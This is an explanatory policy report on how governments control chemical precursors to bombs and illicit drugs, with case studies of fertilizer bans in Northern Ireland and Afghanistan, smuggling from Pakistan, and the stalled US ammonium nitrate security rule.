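# Controlling precursors and inputs after dangerous products have spread

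## Why governments regulate inputs after the end product has spread

An input control restricts the materials or services people need to make a dangerous thing, rather than the thing itself. Governments use input controls mainly against homemade bombs and illegal drugs. They restrict sales of fertilizer, cold medicine, solvents and acids because a few buyers turn these goods into explosives or methamphetamine. The practice dates back at least to the United States' entry into the First World War, when Congress restricted access to both explosives and their "ingredients", according to the US National Academies' *Domestic Chemical Supply Chain* (2018). Researchers and officials have since proposed similar controls on made-to-order DNA and on the computing power behind AI models.

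No government can recall a method once it is public. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) reports that twenty years after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, attackers could still get both instructions and ingredients for bombs. But someone with the instructions still needs the chemicals, and usually has to get them from a business that makes, ships or sells them. Governments can inspect, fine or shut down these suppliers, because they have addresses and a business to lose.

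Nearly everyone else who buys these chemicals wants them for ordinary purposes. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) puts lawful use of listed drug precursors in the European Union (EU) at 10.6 million tonnes a year. The seizures, stopped shipments and thefts that member states reported in 2023 came to about 541 tonnes, or one part in 20,000. The proportion is also small for explosives. The National Academies noted that in 2012 insurgents in Afghanistan could meet their needs with 0.1 percent of Pakistan's output of one fertilizer. Controls therefore have to prevent the small amount of diversion without blocking the much larger lawful trade.

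### Terms

Specialists in illegal drugs use the word *precursor* narrowly. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, defines a precursor as a chemical that becomes part of the drug's final molecule. Pseudoephedrine, the decongestant in many cold tablets, is a precursor of methamphetamine. An essential chemical, such as acetone (nail-polish remover), is a reagent or solvent that is needed to make the drug but does not end up in it.

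Officials often use "precursor" broadly. *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (Bąkowski, 2026) uses the term for any substance that has legitimate commercial or industrial uses but is also used to make illicit drugs. In work on explosives, it means any chemical that someone can blend or react to make a homemade explosive. The usual example is ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer.

A pre-precursor is a chemical from which a precursor can be made. Phenylacetic acid, which perfumers use for its honey-like smell, is a pre-precursor of methamphetamine. A designer precursor is a close chemical relative of a controlled precursor. Producers create it to fall outside the law, and it usually has no lawful use. Scheduling a chemical means adding it to a legal list of controlled substances. The EU most recently scheduled nine drug precursors, with effect from 18 September 2026, after the first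 assessments by its drugs agency, the EUDA (2026).

Diversion means moving a lawfully made chemical into illegal production. In 2011 a Norwegian extremist bought ammonium nitrate by pretending to be a farmer and killed eight people in Oslo with a bomb made from it.

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that most producers must go through and few suppliers serve. A region's only oil refinery is an example because drivers fill up at hundreds of stations, but nearly all the fuel comes from that refinery.

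### The instruments, from mildest to strictest

A chemical is made in a factory or imported through a port, then passes through distributors and wholesalers to a shop, farm supplier or website that sells it to the user. Companies document the early steps well because they need the records for stock and billing. The last sale, to the person who will use the chemical, is the hardest to trace.

The mildest rule requires sellers to keep records. Under the US Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1989, importers, exporters, manufacturers and distributors of listed chemicals had to keep transaction records and show them to inspectors. Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, describes this law and some two dozen later measures in North America. Reporting duties are stricter because sellers must come forward without waiting for an inspection. The 1989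 act required 15 days' notice before an import or export above a set size. Under the rules in the UK government's *Circular 003/2026* (2026), firms must tell the National Crime Agency about unusual orders. Both duties first applied to manufacturers, importers and wholesalers, and legislators later extended them to shops.

Purchase limits apply to retail sales and bind both buyer and seller. Since 2006, US federal law has capped sales of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine at 3.6 grams per customer per day. Licensing rules forbid anyone to handle a chemical without prior permission, and governments can apply them at any point in the supply chain, from importers to hobbyists. In Britain, a business needs a licence to possess, store, make or supply the most sensitive drug precursors. For domestic sales, it must also obtain a declaration of the end user's intended use.

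Concentration limits apply to the product, so they mainly affect makers and shops. They set the strength at which other rules begin to apply. For example, a 2005 US rule extended controls to chemical mixtures with more than 20 percent acetic anhydride, an essential chemical for making heroin. The National Academies found that when the US Department of Homeland Security set a threshold for hydrogen peroxide in its security rules for chemical facilities, several users and distributors began to order a solution just below it. This change makes people safer only if the weaker product is also harder to misuse.

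In reformulation, the manufacturer changes the product so that it no longer serves the illegal purpose. This is the least common of these instruments. In 1998, an earlier National Academies panel listed it as "adulteration", between licensing and a ban, among the options for explosive precursors. The British drug rules encourage it indirectly by exempting mixtures from which the controlled chemical is hard to extract.

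A ban can cover a whole market or only part of it. Northern Ireland and Turkey banned ammonium nitrate. In 2008, Mexico prohibited ephedrine and pseudoephedrine except for federally approved purposes. The EU's 2014 explosives rules were narrower. They barred the general public from certain chemicals by default but allowed member states to grant access through licences or registration, and the ban did not apply to professional users.

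The order is rough, and governments usually apply several instruments to the same chemical. The strictest rule is also not the best on every count. In the National Academies' *Assessing Possible Control Strategies* (2018), a committee compared three ways to treat private buyers of explosive precursors: a ban, a licence, and a registry that buyers sign after showing identification. The committee ranked the ban first for keeping chemicals from attackers and expected it to cost least to run. It ranked the ban last for information, because a prevented sale leaves no record to investigate, and the licence first, because officials vet the applicant. The committee also thought the ban might be the most likely of the three to push attackers towards other chemicals or other kinds of attack. All of these rankings rest on the members' judgement, as they had no data to show how much better one option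 was than another.

### How a control is supposed to work

For drugs, the theory is economic. A rule makes an input scarcer, which Giommoni says gives producers three choices: leave the business, switch to another method or chemical, or smuggle and steal what they can no longer buy. Whichever they choose, production probably falls for a time and costs more. Dealers respond by raising prices or selling a weaker product, so users consume less and fewer end up in hospital.

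The chain can fail at the first step if the rule covers a chemical that producers do not use. The 2005 rule on acetic anhydride mixtures had no visible effect on the US heroin market, perhaps because heroin makers were using the pure chemical. The first step can also fail because illegal producers need so little that a control that stops most diversion may still let enough through.

Higher production costs do not necessarily lead to higher prices. Freylejer and Orr, in a 2023 study that Giommoni and colleagues summarize, estimated that US controls raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the country by 114 to 190 percent. Imports from Mexico then took a larger share of the market, which cut the effect on prices by 62 to 83 percent, so the controls affected American producers as intended but had much less effect on American users.

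The evidence that price affects use is stronger. Research on drug demand consistently finds that when prices rise, people buy less, and overdoses and hospital admissions fall. Treatment admissions are harder to interpret because they also depend on the quality of the services available.

The theory fits bombings badly because a bomber is not supplying a market and may need only one batch, so a moderate rise in cost matters little. A control on explosive precursors has to work by preventing the attacker from getting the chemical, leading them to settle for something less destructive, or causing them to attract attention while trying to buy it.

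### Displacement

Displacement occurs when producers or users switch to another input, place or end product after a control takes effect.

In Europe today, the most visible way drug producers adapt to controls is by changing their inputs. Designer precursors first appeared around 2010, and by 2023 they made up about 90 percent of the 142.5 tonnes of key precursors (those that contain the drug's core molecule) that authorities seized in the EU, according to the European Commission. The Commission attributes the rise of designer precursors to the controls on traditional ones.

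Producers can respond to controls by buying inputs elsewhere or by moving production. After the Czech Republic tightened its rules on methamphetamine precursors in 2009, arrests and hospital admissions for poisoning did not fall. Researchers suggested that organized groups had begun to get the chemicals from neighbouring countries with looser rules. In the United States, production itself moved abroad.

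Attackers who cannot make a homemade explosive may look for commercial or military explosives instead, or switch to another method of attack. Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies and found no evidence that drug users made a similar switch to a different drug.

A control may still have been useful even if producers switched to another input. They presumably had a reason for preferring the original, and the replacement may cost more, work less well or take time to master. How much of the original harm returns, and how soon, has to be measured.

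### How researchers measure the effect

Studies of drug controls use data on price, purity, seizures, arrests, hospital and treatment admissions, and drug use reported in surveys. Price and purity should be considered together because a dealer who is short of supply can charge the same for a weaker product.

Seizures are the most ambiguous of these measures because scarcity can accompany either a fall or a rise. A fall may mean that there is less of the drug to find, or that the police are looking less hard. After the United States regulated sodium permanganate, an essential chemical for making cocaine, in 2006, cocaine seizures there fell by 22 percent, and a research team led by James Cunningham read the fall as a sign of scarcity. In Colombia, seizures rose by 60 percent between 2006 and 2009. Giommoni attributes the rise to a new defence minister who turned the security forces against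 laboratories and traffickers. That campaign could itself have reduced the supply reaching the United States.

Nobody can assign precursor laws to countries at random, so most researchers use an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before an intervention with the trend after it. In its simplest form the model is

y(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + e(t)

where y(t) is, say, the number of hospital admissions in month t, b is the existing trend, D(t) is 0 before the rule and 1 afterwards, and e(t) is random variation. The coefficient c is the estimated effect: the gap between what happened and what the old trend would have produced. Cunningham's team used a more elaborate version that also allows for seasons and for the tendency of one month to resemble the last. Of the 26 studies in the review by Giommoni and colleagues, 24 were interrupted time series. Between them, the 26 studies covered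 37 interventions, of which the reviewers judged 14 effective.

The method's weakness is that something else may have changed at the same time, and the reviewers saw a high risk of this in seven of the studies. A comparison group helps, such as a neighbouring state without the rule or a drug that the rule does not affect. After a 1995 US law on methamphetamine precursors, methamphetamine arrests in California fell by 51 percent while arrests for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change, so a general slackening of drug policing is an unlikely explanation. But this comparison cannot separate the law's effect from that of another event in 1995, when the authorities closed a company that was diverting chemicals. A separate study attributes a 50 percent fall in arrests to that closure.

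Bombings are hard to study this way because they are rare. The United States had two attacks with very large homemade bombs, in 1993 and 1995, and had not had another by 2018. A monthly count that is almost always zero has no trend to project. If a country averages one large bombing every ten years and passes a law that has no effect, the chance of a decade without one is still about 37 percent. The chance of having no attack falls to 5 percent only over a period of about thirty years. The timing of laws adds to the problem, because governments tend to legislate just after an attack, when a return to the normal low rate is likely with or without a new law.

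The National Academies also found that worldwide data on homemade explosives were sparse and that terms were inconsistent across sources. For some American security programmes, the committee could learn how many firms took part and complied, but not how much the programmes had reduced the risk. Bombing counts come close to the data series available for drugs only during an insurgency, when bombs go off week after week.

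## Fertilizer bans against insurgents in Northern Ireland and Afghanistan

Governments banned ammonium nitrate fertilizer in Northern Ireland in 1972 and in Afghanistan in 2010, while insurgents were carrying out bombings. The insurgents had only recently begun using the fertilizer in their bombs. Neither ban applied across the border, where the fertilizer was still on sale.

### Northern Ireland

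The Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, at first made its bombs mainly from gelignite, an explosive used in mines and quarries. The authorities strictly controlled gelignite, and the British Army tried to stop people bringing it in from the Republic of Ireland. The IRA then turned to ammonium nitrate fertilizer and sodium chlorate, a common weedkiller. On 12 June 1972 a minister, Lord Windlesham, told the House of Lords that the IRA had used about 20,000 pounds (9 tonnes) of explosives so far that year, and that more than two thirds of it was fertilizer or weedkiller (Hansard, 1972).

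Until May 1972, the law did not cover ammonium nitrate or sodium chlorate. It defined an explosive as something made or used to cause an explosion, and nobody manufactures fertilizer for that purpose. That month the government widened the definition to include any substance that could serve as an explosive and that a minister thought likely to be used unlawfully as one. The UK Government's *Explosives Regulations (Northern Ireland) 1972* (1972) banned anyone from making, selling or buying either chemical without a licence after 31 May. The rule extended to possession and use a month later, which gave farmers time to use up their stocks or hand them back.

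The regulations also covered any fertilizer with more than 79 percent ammonium nitrate by weight. David Howell, the minister who presented the rules to the House of Commons, said that mixtures above this strength could readily be used as explosives. Farmers could still buy weaker mixtures. The main substitute was nitro-chalk, a blend of ammonium nitrate and chalk. Members of Parliament from Northern Ireland said it would cost farmers about £2 a ton more, because they would need more of it to fertilize the same land.

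Few speakers in that debate, on 5 June, expected much from the ban (Hansard, 1972). John Maginnis, the member for Armagh, compared it to closing time in pubs, saying that a man who wants a drink will get one. He added that practically every householder in his area kept sodium chlorate to kill weeds. Others pointed out that the chemicals were still on open sale in Great Britain and the Republic, and that most customs posts on the Irish border shut at about 6 p.m. Howell himself thought the IRA might switch to other substances, in which case he would consider controlling those too.

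Enoch Powell called the order "pathetic" and made the more basic objection that people in the rest of the United Kingdom could buy the same chemicals and did not make bombs with them. He concluded that the bombing had a political cause and little to do with the supply of fertilizer. He was right that a shortage of fertilizer would not end the conflict. But scarcity may still force a determined group to make fewer or smaller bombs, and his comparison with Great Britain is irrelevant to that.

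The Republic acted ten weeks after the northern ban began. From 10 August, the Irish Government's *Explosives (Ammonium Nitrate and Sodium Chlorate) Order, 1972* (1972) treated both chemicals as explosives, with the same 79 percent limit. This closed the most obvious legal gap, but Great Britain still had no equivalent ban.

The IRA went on making fertilizer bombs for another quarter of a century. Its biggest attacks in London were vehicle bombs of this type, at the Baltic Exchange in April 1992 (three killed), Bishopsgate in April 1993 (one killed) and Docklands in February 1996 (two killed). By then the IRA was not short of fertilizer. The Bishopsgate bomb alone weighed about a tonne, more than a tenth of all the explosive the IRA had used in the first five months of 1972.

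In December 1996, the Northern Ireland Office's *Explosives (Amendment) Regulations (Northern Ireland) 1996* (1996) extended the ban to solutions of ammonium nitrate. They also applied the 79 percent limit to each type of granule in a blended fertilizer; previously, it had applied to the blend as a whole.

These records are not enough to determine how many bombings the 1972 rules prevented. Bombings in Northern Ireland became less frequent after that year, but on 31 July 1972 the British army also retook the "no-go areas" of Belfast and Derry, from which the IRA had operated freely. An interrupted time series could not separate the effects of two changes that came within weeks of each other. The IRA's switch to other sources of explosive is much better documented. Controls on gelignite came first, and within months the IRA was getting most of its explosive from farm suppliers and garden shops.

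The licensing system is still in force after the end of the conflict. The government's November 2025 response to a consultation, the Northern Ireland Office's *Amendments to the Control of Explosives Precursors etc. Regulations (Northern Ireland) 2014* (2025), leaves the list of chemicals under the 1970s controls unchanged. These chemicals now form "Tier 1", for which businesses as well as private buyers need a licence. The government also decided to control four more chemicals, as Great Britain already does. Private buyers will need a licence for hexamine and for stronger grades of hydrochloric and phosphoric acid, and firms will have to report significant thefts and losses of sulfur.

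The office wrote to more than 200 licence holders, trade bodies and politicians and received nine replies, none of which objected. Several respondents said the change would cost them almost nothing because they already worked under strict rules. The British restrictions had already made the four chemicals harder to buy in Northern Ireland, and some residents wrongly believed they needed a licence. The control's low cost and the lack of opposition to it after fifty years do not show that it worked in 1972.

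### The Afghan decree

In Afghanistan, too, fertilizer replaced an earlier source of explosives. Until 2007, insurgents built improvised explosive devices (IEDs) from munitions left over from the Soviet occupation, according to an Afghan general in TerraDaily's *80 pct of bombs in Afghan war made from banned fertiliser*. He put the share made from old munitions at 38 percent in 2008 and 20 percent in 2009, when the other 80 percent were made from chemicals found in fertilizer.

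President Hamid Karzai signed Decree No. 28 on 21 January 2010, after pressure from the United States and other allies, banning the import, production, sale, transport, storage and use of ammonium nitrate fertilizer. Unlike the Northern Irish rules, the import ban had no minimum strength, and the list Afghanistan filed with the World Trade Organization includes mixtures of ammonium nitrate with chalk and similar fillers (WTO, 2020). This mattered because most Afghan bombs contained calcium ammonium nitrate (CAN), a diluted fertilizer of the same kind as nitro-chalk. The filing shows that the ban was still in force in late 2020, the year before the Taliban took power.

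Farmers had one month to hand in their ammonium nitrate in return for compensation towards buying urea, another nitrogen fertilizer, which is not easily used as an explosive. Mining and construction firms could still use ammonium nitrate with a permit. Mary Beth Goodman of the US State Department described these terms at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in November 2010 (*Jamming the IED Assembly Line*, 2011). She said the Afghan government had not yet issued any permits, so Afghan and foreign troops could seize ammonium nitrate in any form without having to show what the owner meant to do with it.

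The control's start date is uncertain. John Woods of the US Department of Homeland Security told the same hearing that Afghanistan had banned imports on 23 September 2009, and he credited that ban with the seizure of 500,000 pounds (about 227 tonnes) in Kandahar that November. If he was right, a study that dates the ban from January 2010 would wrongly count four months of it as pre-ban.

Some Afghan farmers reported large losses after the ban. *Fertiliser Ban Hits Afghan Farmers*, from the Institute for War & Peace Reporting, draws on interviews with growers in Tagab, a district in eastern Afghanistan. One man who used to sell 420 kilograms of dried prunes a year said he had harvested 70 kilograms of plums after the ban. Another said his wheat crop had fallen from eleven tons to four. A local elder complained that the government had offered no replacement, just as it had offered none when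 it outlawed opium.

The head of the provincial agriculture department denied that the ban had any effect and suggested that pests were to blame. A lecturer at an agricultural institute in the next province thought the symptoms pointed to a lack of nitrogen. The evidence is a few interviews from one district, with no comparison to places where farmers had never used the fertilizer. Goodman told the Senate that farmers in Afghanistan and Pakistan did not use CAN widely, so the national loss may have been modest even if Tagab's was severe. But a local grievance can matter in a war over villagers' loyalty. The prune grower had come to believe that Afghanistan's foreign allies wanted to ruin people like him and drive them to fight.

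### Supply from Pakistan

Almost all the fertilizer in Afghan bombs came from two factories in Pakistan, both owned by the Fatima Group of Lahore. Pakistan banned the company from exporting it. But the border is about 1,500 miles long, and officials inspected only a small share of the trucks at its two main crossings, according to *Combating Terrorism* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office.

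Estimates of how much fertilizer leaked vary widely. The US Defense Department told GAO that as little as 240 tons a year went into bombs, about one part in 4,000 of what the two factories could make. Lieutenant General Michael Barbero ran the Pentagon's agency against homemade bombs, the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO). In November 2011 he said that about one percent of the factories' output reached insurgents, according to the U.S. Army's *JIEDDO working to reverse trend for larger IEDs in Afghanistan*. On his production figures, that would be as much as 8,000 tonnes.

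The figure senators heard most often was 85 tons of fertilizer smuggled in a single night. Senator Robert Casey, who chaired the 2010 hearing, took it from the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistani smugglers supplying Afghan bombmakers* (2010). The newspaper's source was the unnamed co-owner of a Pakistani trucking firm, who described convoys of at least twelve trucks leaving every third night. He said he paid about $830 in bribes per truck and had never lost a shipment. At that rate, his firm alone would have carried some 10,000 tons a year, more than forty times the Defense Department's estimate for all the bombs in Afghanistan. He may have been boasting, or most of the cargo may have been used on farms, since GAO noted that Afghans still wanted the fertilizer for farming.

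Barbero told the Senate in December 2012 that troops had seized 30 tons of bomb-making chemicals in 2009 and 440 tons so far in 2012, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Terrorist Networks in Pakistan and the Proliferation of IEDs* (2013). The 2009 figure cannot include the Kandahar seizure, which was several times larger, so the true increase was smaller than these figures indicate. His written testimony to that hearing, *Statement By Lieutenant General Michael D. Barbero* (2012), puts the past year's seizures of ammonium nitrate fertilizer at more than 341 tons and the amount of CAN used in bombs in 2012 at about 200 tons.

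If both numbers are right, and if everything the troops seized was meant for the bombers, the troops were stopping more than 60 percent of the supply. The number of bombs was still close to its peak, so smugglers could evidently lose most of their loads and keep the insurgents supplied. Barbero's summary was that in Afghanistan "we are playing defense".

American officials therefore asked Pakistan in 2010 to ban ammonium nitrate fertilizer and switch to urea. Pakistani officials called that a hard sell in a country where, according to Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, half the workforce depends on agriculture. A spokesman for the Pakistani agriculture ministry said the switch would cost the manufacturer hundreds of thousands of dollars, which seems low for converting a factory. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) puts US spending on research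 and development against IEDs at roughly $4 billion a year at the time, so even a cost many times higher would have been small by comparison.

CAN made up less than 10 percent of the fertilizer used in Pakistan, though officials there told GAO that it suited some areas well. Pakistan restricted fertilizer in the border region, and AgWeb's *The War On Terror* reported that this left farmers there in desperate need of nutrients. In June 2011 Pakistan also adopted a national strategy against IEDs. Eighteen months later Barbero told the Senate that its efforts had made no measurable difference to the number of bombs in Afghanistan or to the flow of chemicals across the border.

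### Pressure on the manufacturer

In 2011 Barbero asked the Fatima Group to dye its fertilizer so that border guards could recognize it, and to track who bought it. The company refused to dye it. An American official who had met its executives said they objected that "it would single us out" as the source, according to HeraldNet's *Fertilizer smuggled into Afghanistan for bombs* (2012). The company then cut off direct contact and referred the Americans to Pakistan's foreign ministry.

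The United States had little to threaten Fatima with. The Commerce Department could bar American firms from trading with the company only if it had proof that Fatima was knowingly selling to insurgents, and officials admitted they had none. Most of the company's customers were small farmers in Pakistan. In December 2012 Barbero told the Senate that the producers had made minor changes to packaging and marketing and had been "less than cooperative".

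Within months he had changed his mind. Fatima had a stake in a planned fertilizer plant in Indiana, which was to raise $1.3 billion in tax-free bonds. The Washington Times (2013) reported on the plan in January 2013, and Indiana's governor, Mike Pence, froze the state's support for it. Around February the company began to talk. It stopped selling CAN in the two Pakistani provinces on the Afghan border and recalled its stock. It put lot numbers on the bags and recorded them in a central database, and it closed some of its distributors after checking for middlemen who existed only on paper. It also started testing a reformulated fertilizer meant to be harder to detonate, and agreed to let the United States test it.

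The newspaper reported that some people at JIEDDO credited its own article. Barbero named several causes, including Pence's decision and the number of Pakistanis killed by homemade bombs. Whatever the cause, the Indiana plant gave American officials leverage over the company that Afghan law and Pakistan's export ban had not provided. Barbero thought the company was sincere, but he said the evidence on whether its measures were reducing the number of bombs was "pretty anecdotal at this point". Pence was not satisfied and in May told the state not to issue the bonds.

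### The shift to potassium chlorate

While the Americans were arguing with Fatima about fertilizer, insurgents were switching to potassium chlorate, which manufacturers use to make matches and textiles. The chemical was not new to them. *Bigger, Badder IEDs in Afghanistan (2010)* mentioned it alongside fertilizer in March 2010, two months after the decree, though its share became large only later.

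| Date | IED events | Fertilizer share | Potassium chlorate share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 9,300 | no figure | no figure | Barbero |
| 2011 | 16,800 | no figure | 13% of IEDs examined (late in the year) | Barbero |
| May 2012 | no figure | more than 80% of homemade explosives | no figure | GAO |
| December 2012 | nearly 14,500 so far that year | about 70% of homemade explosives | 23% of IEDs examined | Barbero |
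| June 2013 | no figure | 47% of homemade explosives | 45% of homemade explosives | The Washington Times, from JIEDDO |

An IED event is a bomb that either explodes or is found before it does. Other official counts differ. Woods told the Senate there were just over 6,000 IEDs in 2009, and GAO reported about 16,500 for 2011. All the counts show a sharp rise after 2009.

The shares must be converted before they can be compared, because some refer to all IEDs and others only to those with homemade explosive. In December 2012 about 85 percent of IEDs contained homemade explosive, so fertilizer was in roughly 60 percent of all IEDs and chlorate in 23 percent. By June 2013 about 80 percent contained homemade explosive, which puts fertilizer at 38 percent of all IEDs and chlorate at 36 percent. StrategyPage's *Why Potassium Chlorate Matters* (2013) gives the chlorate figures as 13, 23 and 45 percent,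 which exaggerates the last increase because the 45 percent refers only to IEDs with homemade explosive. Even after the correction, the change within six months is large.

Afghanistan had also banned imports of potassium chlorate, so Afghan law cannot explain why insurgents switched from one illegal chemical to another. The reason may be supply from Pakistan, where firms imported chlorate legally and insurgents bought it illegally or stole it. Troops also seem to have intercepted a smaller share of the chlorate than of the fertilizer. In Barbero's figures for 2012, chlorate made up about a tenth of the fertilizer and chlorate that troops seized, but was used in more than a quarter of the bombs with homemade explosive. Part of that difference could be because chlorate bombs used smaller charges.

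The reason for the switch to chlorate is still uncertain. Barbero said that insurgents considered chlorate the more effective explosive, so they might have switched even without pressure on fertilizer. StrategyPage says that chlorate cost more, though Barbero's written testimony gives no prices. A higher cost would fit either a shortage of fertilizer or a preference for the stronger product. Chlorate's share had already been rising for twelve months by December 2012, before Fatima stopped its sales near the border, so the company's measures cannot have started the trend, though they may have sped it up.

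In July 2012 GAO listed the availability of substitutes among the obstacles to American efforts. The State Department had reached the same conclusion by December, when Carpenter told the Senate in *Terrorist Networks in Pakistan and the Proliferation of Improvised Explosive Devices* that it was "not enough to single out a lone precursor chemical". By then American officials had also opened talks with chlorate suppliers, and customs services in more than 90 countries were watching trade in 14 explosive precursors under the Global Shield programme.

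### What else changed

IED events rose by 80 percent between 2009, the year before the ban, and 2011, the year after, but the increase might have been larger without the ban. President Barack Obama had announced 30,000 more troops for Afghanistan seven weeks before Karzai signed the decree, and more patrols meant more targets and more people looking for bombs.

The fall that followed is just as hard to interpret. Barbero reported that events were down 8 percent in 2012, but the number of American troops was falling much faster, from a peak of about 100,000 in 2011 to about 68,000 by the end of September 2012. Insurgents were also turning to other targets, and HeraldNet reported that IED attacks on Afghan forces had risen by 76 percent. The count became less reliable in 2013. The Star Tribune's *As US forces pull back, Afghan insurgents find new openings* (2013) reported that Afghan units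 now led the fighting and that details of an attack, which had once reached American analysts in hours, could take weeks.

Casualty figures are a worse guide because they also depend on equipment. In a statement reproduced in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Securing Ammonium Nitrate* (2012), Barbero listed what the troops had received, including signal jammers, mine rollers, hand-held detectors and protective clothing. All of these can save lives even if the supply of explosive stays the same. Detectors also raise the event count, because a bomb that a soldier finds counts as an event.

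The most thorough statistical study of the period comes from Trebbi and colleagues, who obtained declassified military records of 94,679 IED events between 2006 and 2014. These comprised 36,681 explosions, 43,420 bombs that troops neutralized and 14,578 finds of hidden stores. The researchers modelled the conflict as a contest in which each side invests in technology and learns from the other. The insurgents' chance of success in any period is

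A / (A + D)

where A is their accumulated capability to attack and D is the accumulated capability of the government side to defend. If both grow in proportion, the chance stays the same however much either side spends. The records fit that picture. A bomb was as likely to go off in 2014 as in 2006, and one that went off was about as likely to cause casualties among coalition troops. For Afghan forces the casualty rate rose slightly.

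The study examined American spending on detection and protection, so its results bear on the fertilizer ban only indirectly. If the ban had forced insurgents to use much poorer explosives, each explosion should have done less harm, and the records show no such decline. But a ban works mainly by reducing the number of bombs insurgents can build, which the share of bombs that explode does not measure. If insurgents build half as many bombs and the same share explode, the number of explosions halves.

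The same records could support a more direct test, because they give the hour of each event and its location to within several metres. Fatima stopped selling CAN in the two border provinces in early 2013. If that cut supplies, bombings should have fallen earlier in Afghan districts that depended on smugglers from those provinces than in districts with other sources. Comparing the two groups would also account for the troop withdrawal, as long as troops left both at the same rate. The test would have to include chlorate bombs, since a fall in fertilizer bombs alone might only mean that bomb-makers had changed ingredients.

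## Ammonium nitrate rules in the United States after the Oklahoma City bombing

Ammonium nitrate was the main explosive in the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995. The United States still had no federal rule on who could buy ammonium nitrate fertilizer when American officials were urging Pakistan to ban it. In 2007 Congress ordered a control on sales, but in September 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) still had no date for its next step towards one. A separate federal programme required chemical plants to guard their stocks from 2007 until Congress let it expire in 2023.

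### Sales, states and the industry after 1995

The truck bomb that killed 168 people at the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building was made mainly from ammonium nitrate, which was sold openly as a farm product. American dealers sell it mostly in bulk or in bags of 50 pounds (23 kilograms) or more, and DHS (2011) considered the bags easy to steal and misuse.

By 2011 federal agencies regulated almost everything about ammonium nitrate fertilizer except its sale to the user, so a farmer, or someone posing as one, could buy it without any federal check. The Transportation Security Administration ran security checks on the truck drivers who carried it. The Coast Guard required most ships carrying it to send details of every crew member before arriving in port. Exporters needed a licence. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) licensed people who handled finished explosives made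 from it, but did not class ammonium nitrate itself as an explosive.

State governments and the industry filled part of this gap. After the bombing, ATF and fertilizer companies set up "America's Security Begins With You", a voluntary scheme that encouraged sellers to know their customers. Nearly every state also regulated ammonium nitrate as a fertilizer, an explosive or both. According to DHS, a typical state law required buyers and sellers to register with the state and sellers to keep sales records for two years. Many states could inspect and fine dealers.

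Much of the country therefore already had a version of the control that Congress later ordered. But the state laws differed, so a buyer could look for a state with looser rules, much as the IRA could look for supplies across the Irish border. DHS did not list a check against the federal terrorist watchlist among the usual features of state law.

### The Ammonium Nitrate Security Program

Congress passed the federal law in December 2007, more than twelve years after the bombing. The law required DHS to "regulate the sale and transfer of ammonium nitrate" to prevent terrorists from using it. It set the main duties of buyers and sellers but left DHS to decide which mixtures to cover. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is now the DHS agency in charge. Its list, *Ammonium Nitrate Security Statutes and Regulations*, includes a request for comments from October 2008 and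 a proposed rule of 3 August 2011, but no final rule.

Under the proposal, a farmer who wanted the fertilizer would first apply to the government for a registration number. Officials would check the farmer's details against the Terrorist Screening Database, the main federal watchlist, and would normally have to decide within 72 hours. The farmer would then show the seller the number and photo identification. CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program (ANSP)* explains that the seller would check them with the help of a website or call centre, and would have to refuse anyone without a valid number. A farmer could send someone else to collect the fertilizer, but the seller would have to confirm that the farmer had authorized that person.

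Sellers would need to register too. They would have to keep a record of every sale for two years and report any theft or loss within a day of discovering it. Federal inspectors could audit their records. Firms had asked DHS not to require reports of ordinary losses, since the pellets spill and absorb moisture in transit.

The watchlist check would stop only people whom the government already suspected. For everyone else, the programme would record a name with each purchase, which might deter a bomber or help investigators find one. It would do neither if the bomber stole the fertilizer or passed as a registered farmer.

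DHS proposed to cover sales of 25 pounds (11 kilograms) or more of any product with at least 30 percent ammonium nitrate by weight. Northern Ireland's limit of 79 percent was far looser. DHS exempted finished explosives because ATF already regulated them. It also exempted the cold packs in first-aid kits, estimating that regulating them could affect more than six million people, businesses and public bodies for very little gain in security.

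### Why the rule stalled

DHS expected the programme to cost $671 million over ten years, within a range of $300 million to $1.04 billion. About three quarters of the total would come from checks at the point of sale. The department could not estimate how many attacks the rule would prevent, but it calculated that preventing one attack the size of Oklahoma City every 14 years would justify the cost.

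The calculation behind such a break-even figure is

T = L / C

where L is the loss from one attack, C is the yearly cost of the rule, and T is the longest average gap between prevented attacks at which the rule still pays for itself. DHS put C at about $95 million. With T at 14 years, L comes to about $1.3 billion.

The United States had one bombing of this kind in the 23 years from 1995 to 2018. At that rate, even a rule that prevented every such attack would break even only if it cost no more than about $58 million a year. That is within DHS's range of cost estimates, $43 million to $148 million a year, but well below its main estimate. But one attack is too little evidence to establish the rate, and the true risk could be several times higher or lower.

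The test also covered only attacks with ammonium nitrate. If a bomber switched to another explosive because of the rule, the calculation would count an attack as prevented even if just as many people died.

People disagreed from the start about what the rules would cost farmers. When DHS asked for comments in 2008, 33 organizations and individuals replied, including 20 companies and trade associations but only one farmer. All 15 who discussed registration wanted it to be simple. Some thought an online system would be quick and cheap, while others said that many users of the fertilizer had no computer and would have to travel or buy one.

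Many expected the rule to raise the price of ammonium nitrate and reduce its use, because other fertilizers would not be regulated. Some said this would not matter, because farmers bought ammonium nitrate out of habit and could switch without noticing a difference. Others, from states where farmers used a lot of it, disagreed, saying it was the best source of nitrogen for certain crops.

DHS had also asked whether farmers would accept a less explosive alternative, and named one product, Sulf-N 26, that it had already designated as an anti-terrorism technology. A National Academies panel had called this approach "adulteration" in 1998. Commenters disagreed about how easy it would be for farmers to switch. If it was easy, DHS could have had much of the benefit of a ban at little cost to agriculture, but if not, the cost would have fallen on particular crops and regions.

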